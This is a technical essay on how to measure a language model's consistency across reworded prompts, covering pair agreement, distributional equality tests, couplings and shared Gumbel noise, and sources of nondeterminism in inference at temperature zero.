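The figures 0.870 and 0.948 come from *Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya, Priebe and Helm, 2025). They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, about the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. The first prompt was "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" In the paper's text, the second prompt differs only in writing "R.A." instead of "RA".

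The researchers sampled 168,700 responses to each prompt and found "Yes" in 87.0% of responses to the first and 94.8% of responses to the second, a gap of about 80 times its standard error. They also repeated the comparison 100 times at several smaller sample sizes, using Fisher's exact test, and compared the first prompt with itself as a control. With few samples, the results for the reworded pair were much like those for the control, but with many samples the test almost always rejected equality for the reworded pair.

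It is less clear what changed in the prompt, because the caption of the figure reporting these numbers gives the second question as "Was he a great man?" instead of "Was he great?" If the caption is right, the difference is not trivial, since a great statistician need not be a great man and the researchers chose Fisher partly because of the debate over his views on eugenics.

The size of the effect also depends on temperature. Acharyya and colleagues used a high temperature, 1.9, in a later experiment in the same paper. If they used that setting here too, and each answer is a single token, the temperature formula implies probabilities of about 0.974 and 0.996 at a temperature of 1. The total variation distance would fall from 0.078 to 0.022, making the model look more consistent, but "No" would be 6.6 times as probable under the first wording instead of 2.5 times, making it look less consistent.

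### Comparing a prompt with a range of paraphrases

Acharyya and colleagues treat the rejection as correct, since the two distributions do differ. But users who regard the prompts as the same question do not want a test to flag them, and with enough samples, a test of exact equality will flag nearly every rewording. They therefore replace the hypothesis that two prompts have the same distribution with a composite null hypothesis, which covers many possible distributions. The user lists paraphrases of a base prompt, and the hypothesis is that the new prompt's distribution matches that of at least one of them.

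For yes/no questions, each distribution reduces to a single number, the probability of "Yes". The test then works as follows:

1. Draw $m$ paraphrases at random from the list, sample $r$ responses to each, and compute the share of "Yes" answers, $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_m$.
2. Sample $r$ responses to the new prompt and compute its share, $\hat p'$.
3. Find the distance to the nearest paraphrase, $T = \min_j |\hat p_j - \hat p'|$.
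4. Reject the hypothesis if $T$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$.

To choose the threshold, the researchers extend the list's probabilities to the interval $[a,b]$ between the lowest and the highest, and assume that the paraphrases' probabilities are spread evenly over it. Suppose the new prompt's probability is at one end of the interval. The probability of a randomly drawn paraphrase is then within $\epsilon$ of it with probability $\epsilon/(b-a)$, and none of the $m$ paraphrases is that close with probability $(1-\epsilon/(b-a))^m$. For an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and a threshold of $\epsilon = 0.02$, it takes 22 paraphrases to bring this chance of a false alarm below 10%.

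The shares are only estimates, so the full bound on false alarms adds a margin for sampling error:

$$P(T > \epsilon) \le \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon - \sqrt{\log r / r}}{b-a}\right)^{m} + \frac{2m}{\sqrt r}.$$

For 20 paraphrases, the last term stays below 0.1 only if $r$ exceeds 160,000, which means more than three million responses. The procedure first estimates $a$ and $b$ from a small pilot sample, then searches for the values of $\epsilon$, $m$ and $r$ that make the test most sensitive while meeting the false-alarm limit within a fixed budget.

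The researchers tried this on Fisher again. Their list combined optional titles, several forms of his name, "was a" or "worked as a", and "statistician" or "biostatistician", always followed by "Was he a great man?" They collected 333,333 responses for each of about 72 prompts, roughly 24 million responses, which took 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $200. The new test rarely rejected the version with dots in "R.A." It did reject a prompt describing Fisher as a eugenicist and, with a large enough budget, one describing him as a geneticist.

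In one run with a budget of five million responses, the estimated interval was 0.898 to 1, and the procedure chose 26 paraphrases and a threshold of 0.085. A new prompt fails only if it lies more than 0.085 from every sampled paraphrase, so the gap of 0.078 that prompted the study would not be enough. The guarantee is also less secure here than in theory, because the bound above gives about 0.12, over the intended limit of 0.1, and the theorem requires a threshold smaller than $1-b$, which is impossible when the estimate of $b$ is 1. The actual rate of false alarms may still be lower, since the bounds were rather loose in the study's simulations.

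The paper also acknowledges that its assumption of an even spread fails on its own data, where the histogram of the paraphrases' probabilities is visibly uneven. It acknowledges too that no setting met the false-alarm limit for budgets below two million responses. For those budgets, the researchers reused settings from the smallest valid budget, which probably made the test look more sensitive than it is.

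The method also covers only yes/no answers. In a trial with free text, Acharyya and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to describe why Fisher was a great statistician, with and without the dots. They turned the responses into vectors and tested whether the two sets had the same distribution. The test again rejected equality too often for their purposes. Different phrasings usually have different vectors, so comparing the vectors is nearly as strict as comparing strings.

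A more basic problem is that the user supplies the list of paraphrases. Adding one with an unusually high or low probability widens the interval and lets more prompts pass. The interval also covers any gaps between the paraphrases' probabilities. If these cluster around 0.5 and 0.9, a prompt at 0.7 passes even though its probability is not close to any of theirs.

An inconsistent model makes the test lenient for the same reason. If the accepted paraphrases give "Yes" with probabilities anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, almost any new prompt will pass. The test can show that a change to a prompt, such as the use of "eugenicist", matters more than rewording does, but it cannot show that rewording has little effect, as distributional equality requires.

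*Compared to What?* (2026) argues for the same kind of comparison more generally. To test whether a specific edit, such as a change to a patient's description, affects a model, researchers should compare its effect with the distribution of effects from harmless edits, such as paraphrases. The paper suggests adjusting for the number of tokens changed, since larger edits probably shift the output more. It also recommends sampling repeatedly from the unchanged prompt to check that the edit's effect exceeds the model's ordinary randomness. Using the whole distribution of paraphrase effects, not just its extremes, would also make the comparison less sensitive to a single odd paraphrase.

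Acharyya and colleagues suggest another way to set the range. If the probability of "Yes" can change by at most a constant $c$ per unit of distance between prompts, then all prompts within a given distance stay within a known band. If the two dots were the only change, and distance were measured in characters, $c$ would be at least 0.039. A rewording that changed 25 characters could then move the probability by almost 1, so the band would exclude almost nothing. Character counts are also a poor measure of difference in meaning. The researchers allow for a distance designed for the purpose, but someone would have to define it.

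### Many prompts with few samples each

The Fisher experiment used very few prompts and a very large number of responses. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* did the opposite. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, records whether a model would deal first with a person or animal at little risk or with a more vulnerable object. In one example, a dog is standing in shallow water next to an e-book reader that has just fallen in.

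Two judge models cut the 285 rewritten questions to 262. Each gave separate verdicts on whether a rewrite kept the meaning, kept the constraints of the task, was natural English, and changed the wording substantially. One rejection or invalid verdict excluded a rewrite, and the researchers did not repair any. The last criterion matters for comparison with the Fisher prompts, because an edit as small as adding two dots would have failed it.

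The researchers then sampled four responses to each rewrite from four models and compared them with four existing responses to each original. The table gives the percentage of responses that put the person or animal first, and the change, in percentage points, in the share of questions where at least one of the four responses did so.

| Model | Original | Rewrite | Change (95% interval) | Change in questions with at least one (95% interval) |
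|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69 | 11.74 | −2.96 (−6.30 to 0.28) | −5.73 (−11.89 to 0.84) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37 | 19.47 | 2.10 (−4.82 to 9.06) | 0.00 (−8.55 to 8.56) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70 | 15.65 | −1.05 (−5.64 to 3.78) | −5.34 (−12.90 to 2.53) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63 | 73.00 | −5.63 (−22.27 to 9.78) | −3.05 (−19.92 to 12.89) |

All eight intervals include zero, so the researchers report no statistically reliable shift. This does not show that the distributions match, because the intervals also include other values. To conclude that a change is small, the whole interval has to lie within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 points on the share of responses, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi pass and Jev does not. With 5 points, none does. The intervals are wide partly because the 262 questions come from only 34 scenarios, and questions from the same scenario tend to get similar answers.

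The figures are also averages over questions, while distributional equality must hold for each pair of prompts. If rewording raised the probability of choosing the dog from 0.1 to 0.3 on half the questions and lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on the other half, the average would stay the same, even though every pair would have a total variation distance of 0.2. Four responses per prompt are too few to detect such a shift on a single question, because the estimated probability can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

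GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the free-text answers to the rewrites, whereas Mistral and Gemma models had labelled most of the answers to the originals. A difference between these judges could hide a real shift or create a false one. This does not affect Jev, whose structured choices needed no judge. GLM 5.3 Flash was both a judge of the rewrites and one of the models under test. The researchers limit their conclusion to the rewrites they tested and do not claim that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

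## How agreement and equality of distributions imply or fail to imply each other

Agreement and distributional equality can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of prompts, and some simple algebra shows how far apart they can come. Number the answer classes from 1 to $k$. Let $p_i$ be the probability of class $i$ under one prompt and $q_i$ its probability under the paraphrase. For independent draws, the pair agreement is

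$$A = \sum_i p_i q_i ,$$

and $d$ stands for the total variation distance between the two distributions.

### High agreement requires nearly fixed answers

Neither $p_i$ nor $q_i$ exceeds 1, so their product is at most the smaller of the two. That smaller number equals $p_i$ minus any excess of $p_i$ over $q_i$, and these excesses add up to $d$. Summing over the classes gives

$$A \;\le\; \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i) \;=\; 1-d .$$

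Pair agreement is also a weighted average of the $p_i$, with the $q_i$ as weights. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so $A \le \max_i p_i$, and by the same argument $A \le \max_i q_i$.

If pair agreement is at least $1-\delta$, the total variation distance between the two output distributions is at most $\delta$, and each prompt has an answer that the model gives with probability at least $1-\delta$. For example, 99% agreement implies a distance of at most 0.01 and, for each prompt, an answer that the model gives at least 99% of the time.

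Both prompts must favour the same answer whenever $A$ is above one half. To see why, take the answer that has probability $s > \frac12$ under the first prompt, and let $t$ be its probability under the second. Two responses can match only if both give this answer or neither does, so

$$A \;\le\; st + (1-s)(1-t) \;=\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2s-1)(2t-1) .$$

The right-hand side is above one half only if $t$ is too.

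Conversely, if both prompts put at least $1-\eta$ on the same class, both responses land there with probability at least $(1-\eta)^2$, so $A \ge (1-\eta)^2$ and disagreement is at most about $2\eta$. With 99% on the same answer for both prompts, pair agreement is at least 0.980. High pair agreement is therefore nearly equivalent to both prompts giving the same answer almost deterministically. In the running example, the bounds place $A$ between 0.757 and 0.870, and the actual value is 0.832.

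### Equal distributions with low agreement, and different distributions with the same agreement

Distributional equality does not imply agreement. When $p = q$, the pair agreement equals the self-agreement $\sum_i p_i^2$, which can be very low. A model that picks uniformly from the same 100 answers for every wording satisfies distributional equality exactly, but its answers to two wordings match only 1% of the time, the lowest self-agreement possible with 100 answers.

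A given level of agreement also does not show whether the distributions are equal. Suppose a prompt gives "Yes" and "No" with probability 0.5 each, so two outputs sampled from it agree half the time. If a reworded prompt gives "Yes" with probability $q_1$ and "No" with probability $q_2 = 1 - q_1$, its outputs also agree with those of the original prompt half the time, because $0.5\,q_1 + 0.5\,q_2 = 0.5$. Agreement between the two prompts is therefore 0.5 whether rewording leaves the probability of "Yes" at 0.5 or raises it to 0.9.

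| First prompt | Second prompt | Pair agreement | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 100 answers | The same | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.820 | 0 |
| 0.870, 0.130 | 0.948, 0.052 | 0.832 | 0.078 |
| 0.870, 0.130 | 1, 0 | 0.870 | 0.130 |

In the last two rows, agreement and distance rise together. For a fixed first prompt, pair agreement is highest when the second prompt always gives the first one's most probable answer. A developer who keeps the rewording with the highest agreement will therefore tend to choose one that puts most of its probability on a single answer, even if a rewording that spreads its probability more evenly is closer to the original distribution.

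Tests based on similarity scores can have a related weakness. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes drawing an equal number of independent responses to an original prompt and an edited one, then comparing them through similarity scores. A permutation test shuffles the pooled data to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. The paper cautions that a null result means only that the test detected no shift in those scores, and the full distributions may still differ. If the scores compared only matches within the first prompt with matches across prompts, the second and third rows of the table would be indistinguishable.

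### Separating the effect of wording from the model's own randomness

Expanding the square of each difference gives an identity that connects the two definitions:

$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2 \;=\; \sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i q_i^2 - 2\sum_i p_i q_i .$$

The first two terms on the right are the self-agreements of the two prompts, and the last is twice their pair agreement. The left side is zero exactly when the distributions are equal, so pair agreement then equals the average of the two self-agreements. Otherwise, it is lower than that average.

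For the running example,

$$0.7738 + 0.9014 - 2 \times 0.8315 = 0.0122 .$$

The average self-agreement is 0.8376, and pair agreement is only 0.0061 lower. Answers to the two wordings contradict each other 16.8% of the time. If a coin flip chose one wording and both answers came from it, they would still contradict each other 16.2% of the time. Almost all the contradictions in this example therefore come from the randomness of the answers rather than the change of wording.

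The baseline has to include the self-agreement of both prompts. The pair agreement of 0.832 is higher than the first prompt's self-agreement of 0.774, although the distributions differ. Someone who measured only the first prompt's self-agreement might wrongly conclude that rewording makes the model more consistent with itself. The pair agreement is higher because the second prompt gives more lopsided answers, which usually match other answers more often.

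A small sum of squares can correspond to a large difference between distributions when there are many classes. With two classes the sum is $2d^2$, where $d$ is the total variation distance, so a sum of 0.0122 corresponds to a distance of 0.078. With $k$ classes the sum can be as low as $4d^2/k$. In the earlier example, where a model picks a number from 1 to 100 under one wording and from 101 to 200 under the other, the sum is only 0.02, even though the two wordings never give the same number. The individual terms show the difference, because each self-agreement is 0.01 while the pair agreement is 0. Researchers can estimate all three terms by counting matches among sampled responses.

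A nonzero divergence may still be no larger than a harmless edit would cause. *Compared to What?* uses a one-sided paired t-test to compare the divergences that harmless edits and the edits being studied produce for each prompt.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how repetitive language models are when a request has many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They sampled 50 responses per model to each of 100 such requests and averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of responses to the same request. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. They also report that paraphrases of a request lead to responses that overlap word for word. The identity shows that similarity across two prompts has to be compared with the similarity within each, so this overlap alone does not establish that wording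 makes little difference.

The identity carries over to embeddings. Scale every vector to length 1, so that cosine similarity is the dot product. For independent responses, the average similarity between two prompts is then the dot product of their mean vectors, $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$, and the average similarity within a prompt is the squared length of its mean vector. Hence

$$\lVert \mu_p - \mu_q \rVert^2 = W_p + W_q - 2C ,$$

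where $W_p$ and $W_q$ are the average similarities within each prompt and $C$ is the average similarity across them. Similarity across two wordings therefore shows how far apart the mean vectors are only if both $W_p$ and $W_q$ are known.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.82 among responses to an original prompt and 0.78 between these responses and responses to a paraphrase. The squared distance between the mean vectors then depends on $W_q$, the average similarity among responses to the paraphrase. If $W_q$ is also 0.82, the squared distance is 0.08, and if $W_q$ is 0.9, it is 0.16. If the paraphrase produces more varied responses, with $W_q$ at 0.75, the squared distance is 0.01, and most of the drop from 0.82 to 0.78 reflects the greater variety. A distance of zero would show only that the mean vectors are equal, and quite different distributions can have the same mean vector.

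The similarities are also hard to translate into rates of agreement. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between responses that expressed different ideas for the same prompt. The median was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the main threshold they use to reassess the original paper's claim of convergence. Responses to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, so an average of 0.78 is much closer to the typical similarity of different ideas for the same prompt than to that of unrelated responses. There was still some convergence, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

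Schaeffer and colleagues also classified answers without using embeddings. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model, Claude Fable 5, label what each response compared time to. Of the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. Two responses drawn at random from those 617 therefore make the same comparison between 72% and 75% of the time. Labeling responses to a paraphrase of the prompt in the same way would give the other two terms of the identity.

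### The coupling lemma

So far the two responses have been drawn independently. Software can also draw them jointly while leaving each prompt's output distribution unchanged. Such a joint draw is called a coupling, and it can change how often the responses match. By the coupling lemma, the responses disagree with probability at least $d$ under any coupling, and some coupling achieves exactly $d$.

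A similar argument gives the lower bound. Both responses fall in class $i$ with probability at most $\min(p_i, q_i)$, because one falls there with probability $p_i$ and the other with probability $q_i$. Summing over classes shows that they agree with probability at most $1-d$, and so disagree with probability at least $d$.

Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, set out a standard procedure that reaches the bound:

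1. Draw an answer $a$ from $p$.
2. With probability $\min(1, q_a/p_a)$, use $a$ as the second answer too.
3. Otherwise, draw the second answer from the classes that are more probable under $q$, in proportion to their excess $q_i - p_i$.

In the running example, suppose we first draw an answer to the original wording. If it is "Yes", the second answer is always "Yes", because "Yes" is more probable under the new wording. If it is "No", the second answer is also "No" with probability $0.052/0.130 = 0.4$ and is otherwise "Yes". The two answers therefore disagree with probability $0.130 \times 0.6 = 0.078$, compared with 0.168 for independent draws. The reworded prompt still gives "Yes" with probability $0.870 + 0.078 = 0.948$.

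By the lemma, two prompts have equal output distributions exactly when some coupling makes their answers always agree. *SpecTr* (2023) notes one direction of this for single tokens: if the distributions are equal, the second draw can always copy the first. Pair agreement with independent draws is the probability of agreement under one particular coupling. It is usually well below the highest probability any coupling achieves, because independent draws can differ even when the distributions are equal.

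Some couplings give lower agreement than independent sampling. In the running example, which has two yes/no prompts, agreement can range from 0.818 to 0.922 depending on the coupling. Independent draws give 0.832, near the bottom of that range.

### One shared random number

The simplest way to couple two prompts is to reuse a random number. To sample an answer, software can lay the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draw a number $u$ uniformly from it, and output the answer whose segment contains $u$. Suppose "Yes" comes first for both wordings and both use the same $u$. Both answers are then "Yes" when $u$ is below 0.870 and "No" when it is above 0.948. They differ only when $u$ falls between these values, which has probability 0.078, the lowest any coupling can achieve here.

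The order of the segments matters. If "Yes" came first for one wording and "No" for the other, the answers would match only when $u$ fell between 0.052 and 0.870. The probability of a match would then be 0.818, the lowest possible for these two distributions, so the answers would conflict more often than if they were sampled independently.

With more than two answers, sampling with a shared number $u$ can produce much less agreement than the best coupling, even when the answers are in the same order. Suppose one prompt gives ten answers probability 0.1 each, and a second prompt moves the tenth answer's probability to the first, which then has 0.2. The total variation distance is 0.1, so the best coupling agrees 90% of the time. But the longer first segment shifts the second through ninth segments by their full width, so none of them overlaps its counterpart. The answers match only when $u$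 is below 0.1, which happens 10% of the time, the same rate as with independent draws.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, studied this effect for token vocabularies. He held the total variation distance $d$ between two synthetic distributions at 0.18 and varied the vocabulary from 32 to 100,000 tokens, with three levels of randomness in the starting distribution. The best coupling agreed with probability 0.820 in all twelve combinations, while sharing one number per token gave agreement between 0.0044 and 0.631. The figures for sharing numbers depend heavily on how he produced the difference between the distributions, but the best coupling's agreement is $1-d$ for any pair of distributions. He did not test a language model.

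Mahale also found that sorting tokens by probability, as some samplers do, could lower or raise agreement. Sorting helps when both distributions concentrate on the same few tokens, because their sorted orders are then similar. Otherwise each prompt may have its own order, which can lower agreement, as in the yes/no example. He therefore recommends either an order that does not depend on the prompt or the best coupling, which needs no order. The best coupling requires both prompts' distributions at each draw, so the network must do an extra computation for every token.

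### Shared noise for every answer

Software can avoid this cost by sharing more random numbers. In the Gumbel-max method, it adds a random number to the score of every possible token and outputs the token with the highest total. If the numbers come from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly the probability that the model gives it. Two prompts can use the same noise, and neither needs the other's probabilities. A change in one token's probability no longer moves the segments of the others. Daliri and colleagues prove that the two outputs then match with probability

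$$\sum_j \frac{1}{\sum_i \max(p_i/p_j,\; q_i/q_j)} \;\ge\; \frac{1-d}{1+d} ,$$

where the sum over $j$ leaves out any answer that has probability zero under either prompt. In the example with ten answers, shared noise gives an agreement of 0.827, compared with 0.1 for a single shared number and 0.9 for the best coupling. With only two answers the formula gives exactly $1-d$, so the running example again reaches 0.922.

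Daliri and colleagues tried this on real next-token distributions. They were interested in speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next tokens and a large one checks them, so more matches make generation faster. They compared Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with its 2-billion-parameter version on 32 tokens of text per query, drawing 20,000 pairs of samples for each token. Shared Gumbel noise often came close to the best possible agreement. Their distributions came from two models given the same text, but the same formula applies to one model given two prompts.

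When there are several paraphrases, no method can always reach the best possible agreement for every pair. In an example from Daliri and colleagues, the three possible answers have probabilities (½, ½, 0) under one prompt, (½, 0, ½) under a second and (0, ½, ½) under a third. Each pair of prompts has a total variation distance of ½, so the outputs of any two could agree half the time if they were coupled without regard to the third. But no answer is possible under all three prompts, so at most one pair can match on any draw. At least one pair therefore matches no more than a third of the time.

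*Pairwise optimal coupling of multiple random variables* (2019) shows that all the pairs can still be within a modest factor of their minimum disagreement simultaneously. With shared Gumbel noise, which also achieves this, each pair disagrees with probability at most $2d/(1+d)$, less than twice the minimum $d$, however many paraphrases there are. For yes/no questions, one shared $u$ achieves the minimum for every pair.

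### Asking what the same randomness would have produced

Shared randomness can also show what an individual response would have been if the prompt had used the other wording and the model's random choices had been the same. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this to generated student essays. It records the Gumbel noise used to generate an essay, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise, so that the new essay reflects the new score but stays similar to the first. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) doesn't need recorded noise. It samples noise values that could have produced a given text, which can then be reused with a changed model.

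In the running example, if the model answers "No" to the original wording, it also answers "No" to the new wording with probability 0.4 when the randomness is the same, but with probability only 0.052 when the answers are sampled independently. The 0.052 measures how likely the model is to repeat its answer on a fresh attempt, while the 0.4 is closer to measuring the effect of the wording itself.

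Mahale built a toy system that shows both the advantage of shared randomness and a pitfall. The system first draws a random bit that affects nothing else. It then draws a second random bit, and a later step copies that second bit with probability 0.9 and otherwise flips it. The outcome is the average of the second bit and the bit this later step produces. To measure a step's influence, Mahale redrew its bit and reran everything after it.

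In his worked example, redrawing the irrelevant bit with fresh randomness in the later steps changed the expected outcome by −0.50, the same as redrawing the decisive bit. When the later steps reused the original randomness, the effect of redrawing the irrelevant bit was exactly 0, while that of redrawing the decisive bit was still −0.50. But in about one run in ten, the decisive bit's effect was also exactly 0, because the original randomness made the later step reverse the bit, and the average of a bit and its opposite is always one half.

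A match under one set of shared numbers is therefore weak evidence that two prompts have equal output distributions. In the running example, 92.2% of the possible values of $u$ give the same answer to both wordings, even though the distributions differ.

### Why HyperPCTL\* does not express couplings

HyperPCTL and the pair operator that Wang and colleagues gave HyperPCTL\* always draw runs independently. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) applies HyperPCTL to systems whose runs also involve choices, again using a product of separate copies of the system. In the running example, a formula about the probability that two runs agree therefore always refers to 0.832 and cannot require the runs to use the same random numbers.

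HyperPCTL\* can still express the best possible agreement, $\sum_i \min(p_i,q_i)$, using only the probabilities of single runs. It permits arithmetic on probabilities, including square roots, and $\min(x,y)=\tfrac12\big(x+y-\sqrt{(x-y)^2}\big)$. A formula requiring the best possible agreement to be at least $1-\delta$ bounds the total variation distance by $\delta$. This formula is simpler than the subtraction formula for HyperPCTL, which compares the probabilities of every set of classes.

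Another option is to use a larger Markov chain, in which each state would hold both texts so far and each step would extend both with the same random numbers. Whether both texts end in the same answer class would then be a property of a single run, and ordinary PCTL could express its probability. The coupling would be built into the chain, so a different coupling would require a new chain.

### Long responses

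Even with a good coupling, two long responses usually differ at some point. Suppose the distance between the two prompts' next-token distributions is 0.01 at each step for as long as the texts are identical, and the software uses the best coupling for each token. The texts are then identical after 100 tokens with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With Mahale's distance of 0.18 per token, the probability is about 14% after only ten tokens.

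Choosing the best coupling for each token separately does not maximize the probability that whole texts agree. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and each step gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 under one prompt and 0.6 and 0.4 under the other. Coupling each token separately keeps two-token texts identical with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. But the distance between the two distributions over two-token texts is only 0.11, so by the coupling lemma the best joint coupling keeps them identical with probability 0.89. The joint coupling does better because a token that is likelier under one prompt can offset an earlier one that was less likely. *On maximal agreement couplings* (2016) proves that a single coupling can reach the optimum for every length at once, so that the first disagreement comes as late as possible. Software using this coupling would have to track the probability of the text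 so far under each prompt.

Reusing the random numbers achieves much less once two texts have diverged, because the same number may select unrelated words in each. The software also has to attach each random number to a position in the text. If it takes numbers from one running sequence instead, an extra draw in one response shifts all the later numbers. Mahale avoids this by computing each number from the run, the step and the repetition. Sharing numbers also relies on the network computing the same scores for the same text, which deployed systems do not always do.

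Two texts that diverge can still reach the same answer, and only the answer class matters for consistency. The coupling lemma applies to classes as well as to strings. In the running example, the model could write a long explanation before its "Yes" or "No". If the probabilities of the final answers stayed at 0.870 and 0.948, agreement would be between 0.818 and 0.922 under any scheme for sharing randomness. If the explanations also diverged early, identical seeds would guarantee an agreement of only 0.818.

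## The same prompt asked twice: determinism, majority voting and self-consistency

Both definitions also apply when the two prompts are identical. Pair agreement then becomes self-agreement, which is 0.774 for the original wording in the running example. If every pair of answers must match, self-agreement must be 1, so the model must be deterministic, at least in its answer class.

Security researchers use a closely related requirement called observational determinism, under which any two runs with the same public inputs must look the same to an observer. A program that flips a coin and prints the result violates this requirement but satisfies probabilistic noninterference, because its output reveals nothing about any secret.

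Distributional equality is trivially true for identical prompts if the model and settings are fixed, because every distribution equals itself. It is informative only if the model or settings may have changed between requests. For example, a provider might have replaced the model or stored its weights less precisely to save money.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

At temperature zero, identical scores would always produce identical text, but in practice the scores vary slightly. Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding $10^{20}$ to 0.1 and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives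 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the same prompt can give different results mainly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests a server processes together. Software splits long sums into blocks to keep the processor busy, and the best split depends on the batch size. A busier server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. A common explanation is instead that graphics processors do many additions in parallel, and chance decides which core finishes first. However, a language model's computation of its scores normally has no step that depends on which core finishes first, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave results identical to the last bit.

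The server as a whole can still be deterministic, because the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But each user controls only one of those requests and can't see the others, which affect what the user observes. The other requests correspond to the secret input in observational determinism.

To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two completions drawn at random would therefore be identical less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first divergence was not a contradiction.

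The lab then replaced the relevant operations with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. These versions were slower in a separate speed test on a smaller model, where 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost equally probable. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran ten questions on each of four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, 50 times per configuration, alongside randomly chosen other questions. They compared the runs only up to the point where the texts diverged. For about 90% of the ten most likely tokens at each position, the probability varied by less than 0.01% across the runs. For roughly 1%, it varied by as much as 5%.

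The variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1, although the underlying scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range. This follows from the temperature formula: with two tokens at temperature 1, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes a probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.025 and a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001.

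At temperature zero, rounding changes the text only when it reverses the order of the top two tokens. But a long response contains many choices, and one reversal can change all the text that follows. Above temperature zero, rounding slightly changes the sampling probabilities, so even a fixed model's output distribution varies slightly from batch to batch. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, but they used only single processors and batches of up to 16 requests, so large commercial deployments may behave differently.

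### Repeated requests to commercial models

The determinism appendix of *The Great Pretender* (May 2026) describes sending each prompt in a set ten times to two Anthropic models at temperature zero. The rate of exact matches was 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it also depended on the prompt. Identical strings are a stricter standard than identical answers. In a coding experiment, *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports between 3 and 21 distinct files in every 50 runs of three Claude 4.5 models, but under a given condition, every version of the file that a model produced gave the same measured result.

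The answer class can change too. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) asked seven commercial models whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a given requirement. The possible labels were "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine". Suzuki tested each model through two access routes and sent each of 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days.

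Ten of the fourteen combinations of model and route changed the label of at least one prompt within a day, and two more did so only from one day to another. For GPT-6 Luna on Microsoft's Azure service, two runs of the same prompt gave different labels 13.7% of the time on average. Suzuki works for a company that built a deterministic alternative. His study measures whether labels repeat but not whether they are correct.

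In Suzuki's study, eight of the fourteen combinations rejected temperature zero, and four Google ones accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it. That left only Claude Haiku 4.5. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) likewise reports that three models of Anthropic's Claude 5 generation accept no sampling settings. On Anthropic's own service, Haiku 4.5 changed its label on 4 of 70 prompts and its text on 31. On Amazon's service, the same version changed no labels and only two texts. Determinism therefore depends on how a provider runs a model as well as on the model itself.

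Comparing a model's answers to the same prompt can be informative, as with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each day, it gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt. But the label changed from the first day to the second on one prompt through one of Google's routes and on two through the other, although the model's name stayed the same. If two labels had been equally likely throughout and the runs independent, five of one followed by five of the other would occur on average in only one of 512 prompts. A change in how Google served the model is a more natural explanation, though the study can't confirm it.

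Suzuki also tested the batch explanation directly on an open model, Gemma 4 31B, with eight programs sending requests at once. With the fixed order of additions switched on, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time, but the run took 18% longer. With it switched off, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the label on 5. Even with the fixed order, outputs changed when he used a different type of graphics processor or different scheduling settings.

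### Checking a provider with a shared seed

Outputs can also be reproducible above temperature zero. A seed is a number from which software computes a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an addition to SGLang, a program for running language models, that computes the Gumbel noise for each token from a seed. The same prompt and seed always give the same response. In tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one. The deterministic mode's average slowdown was about 34%.

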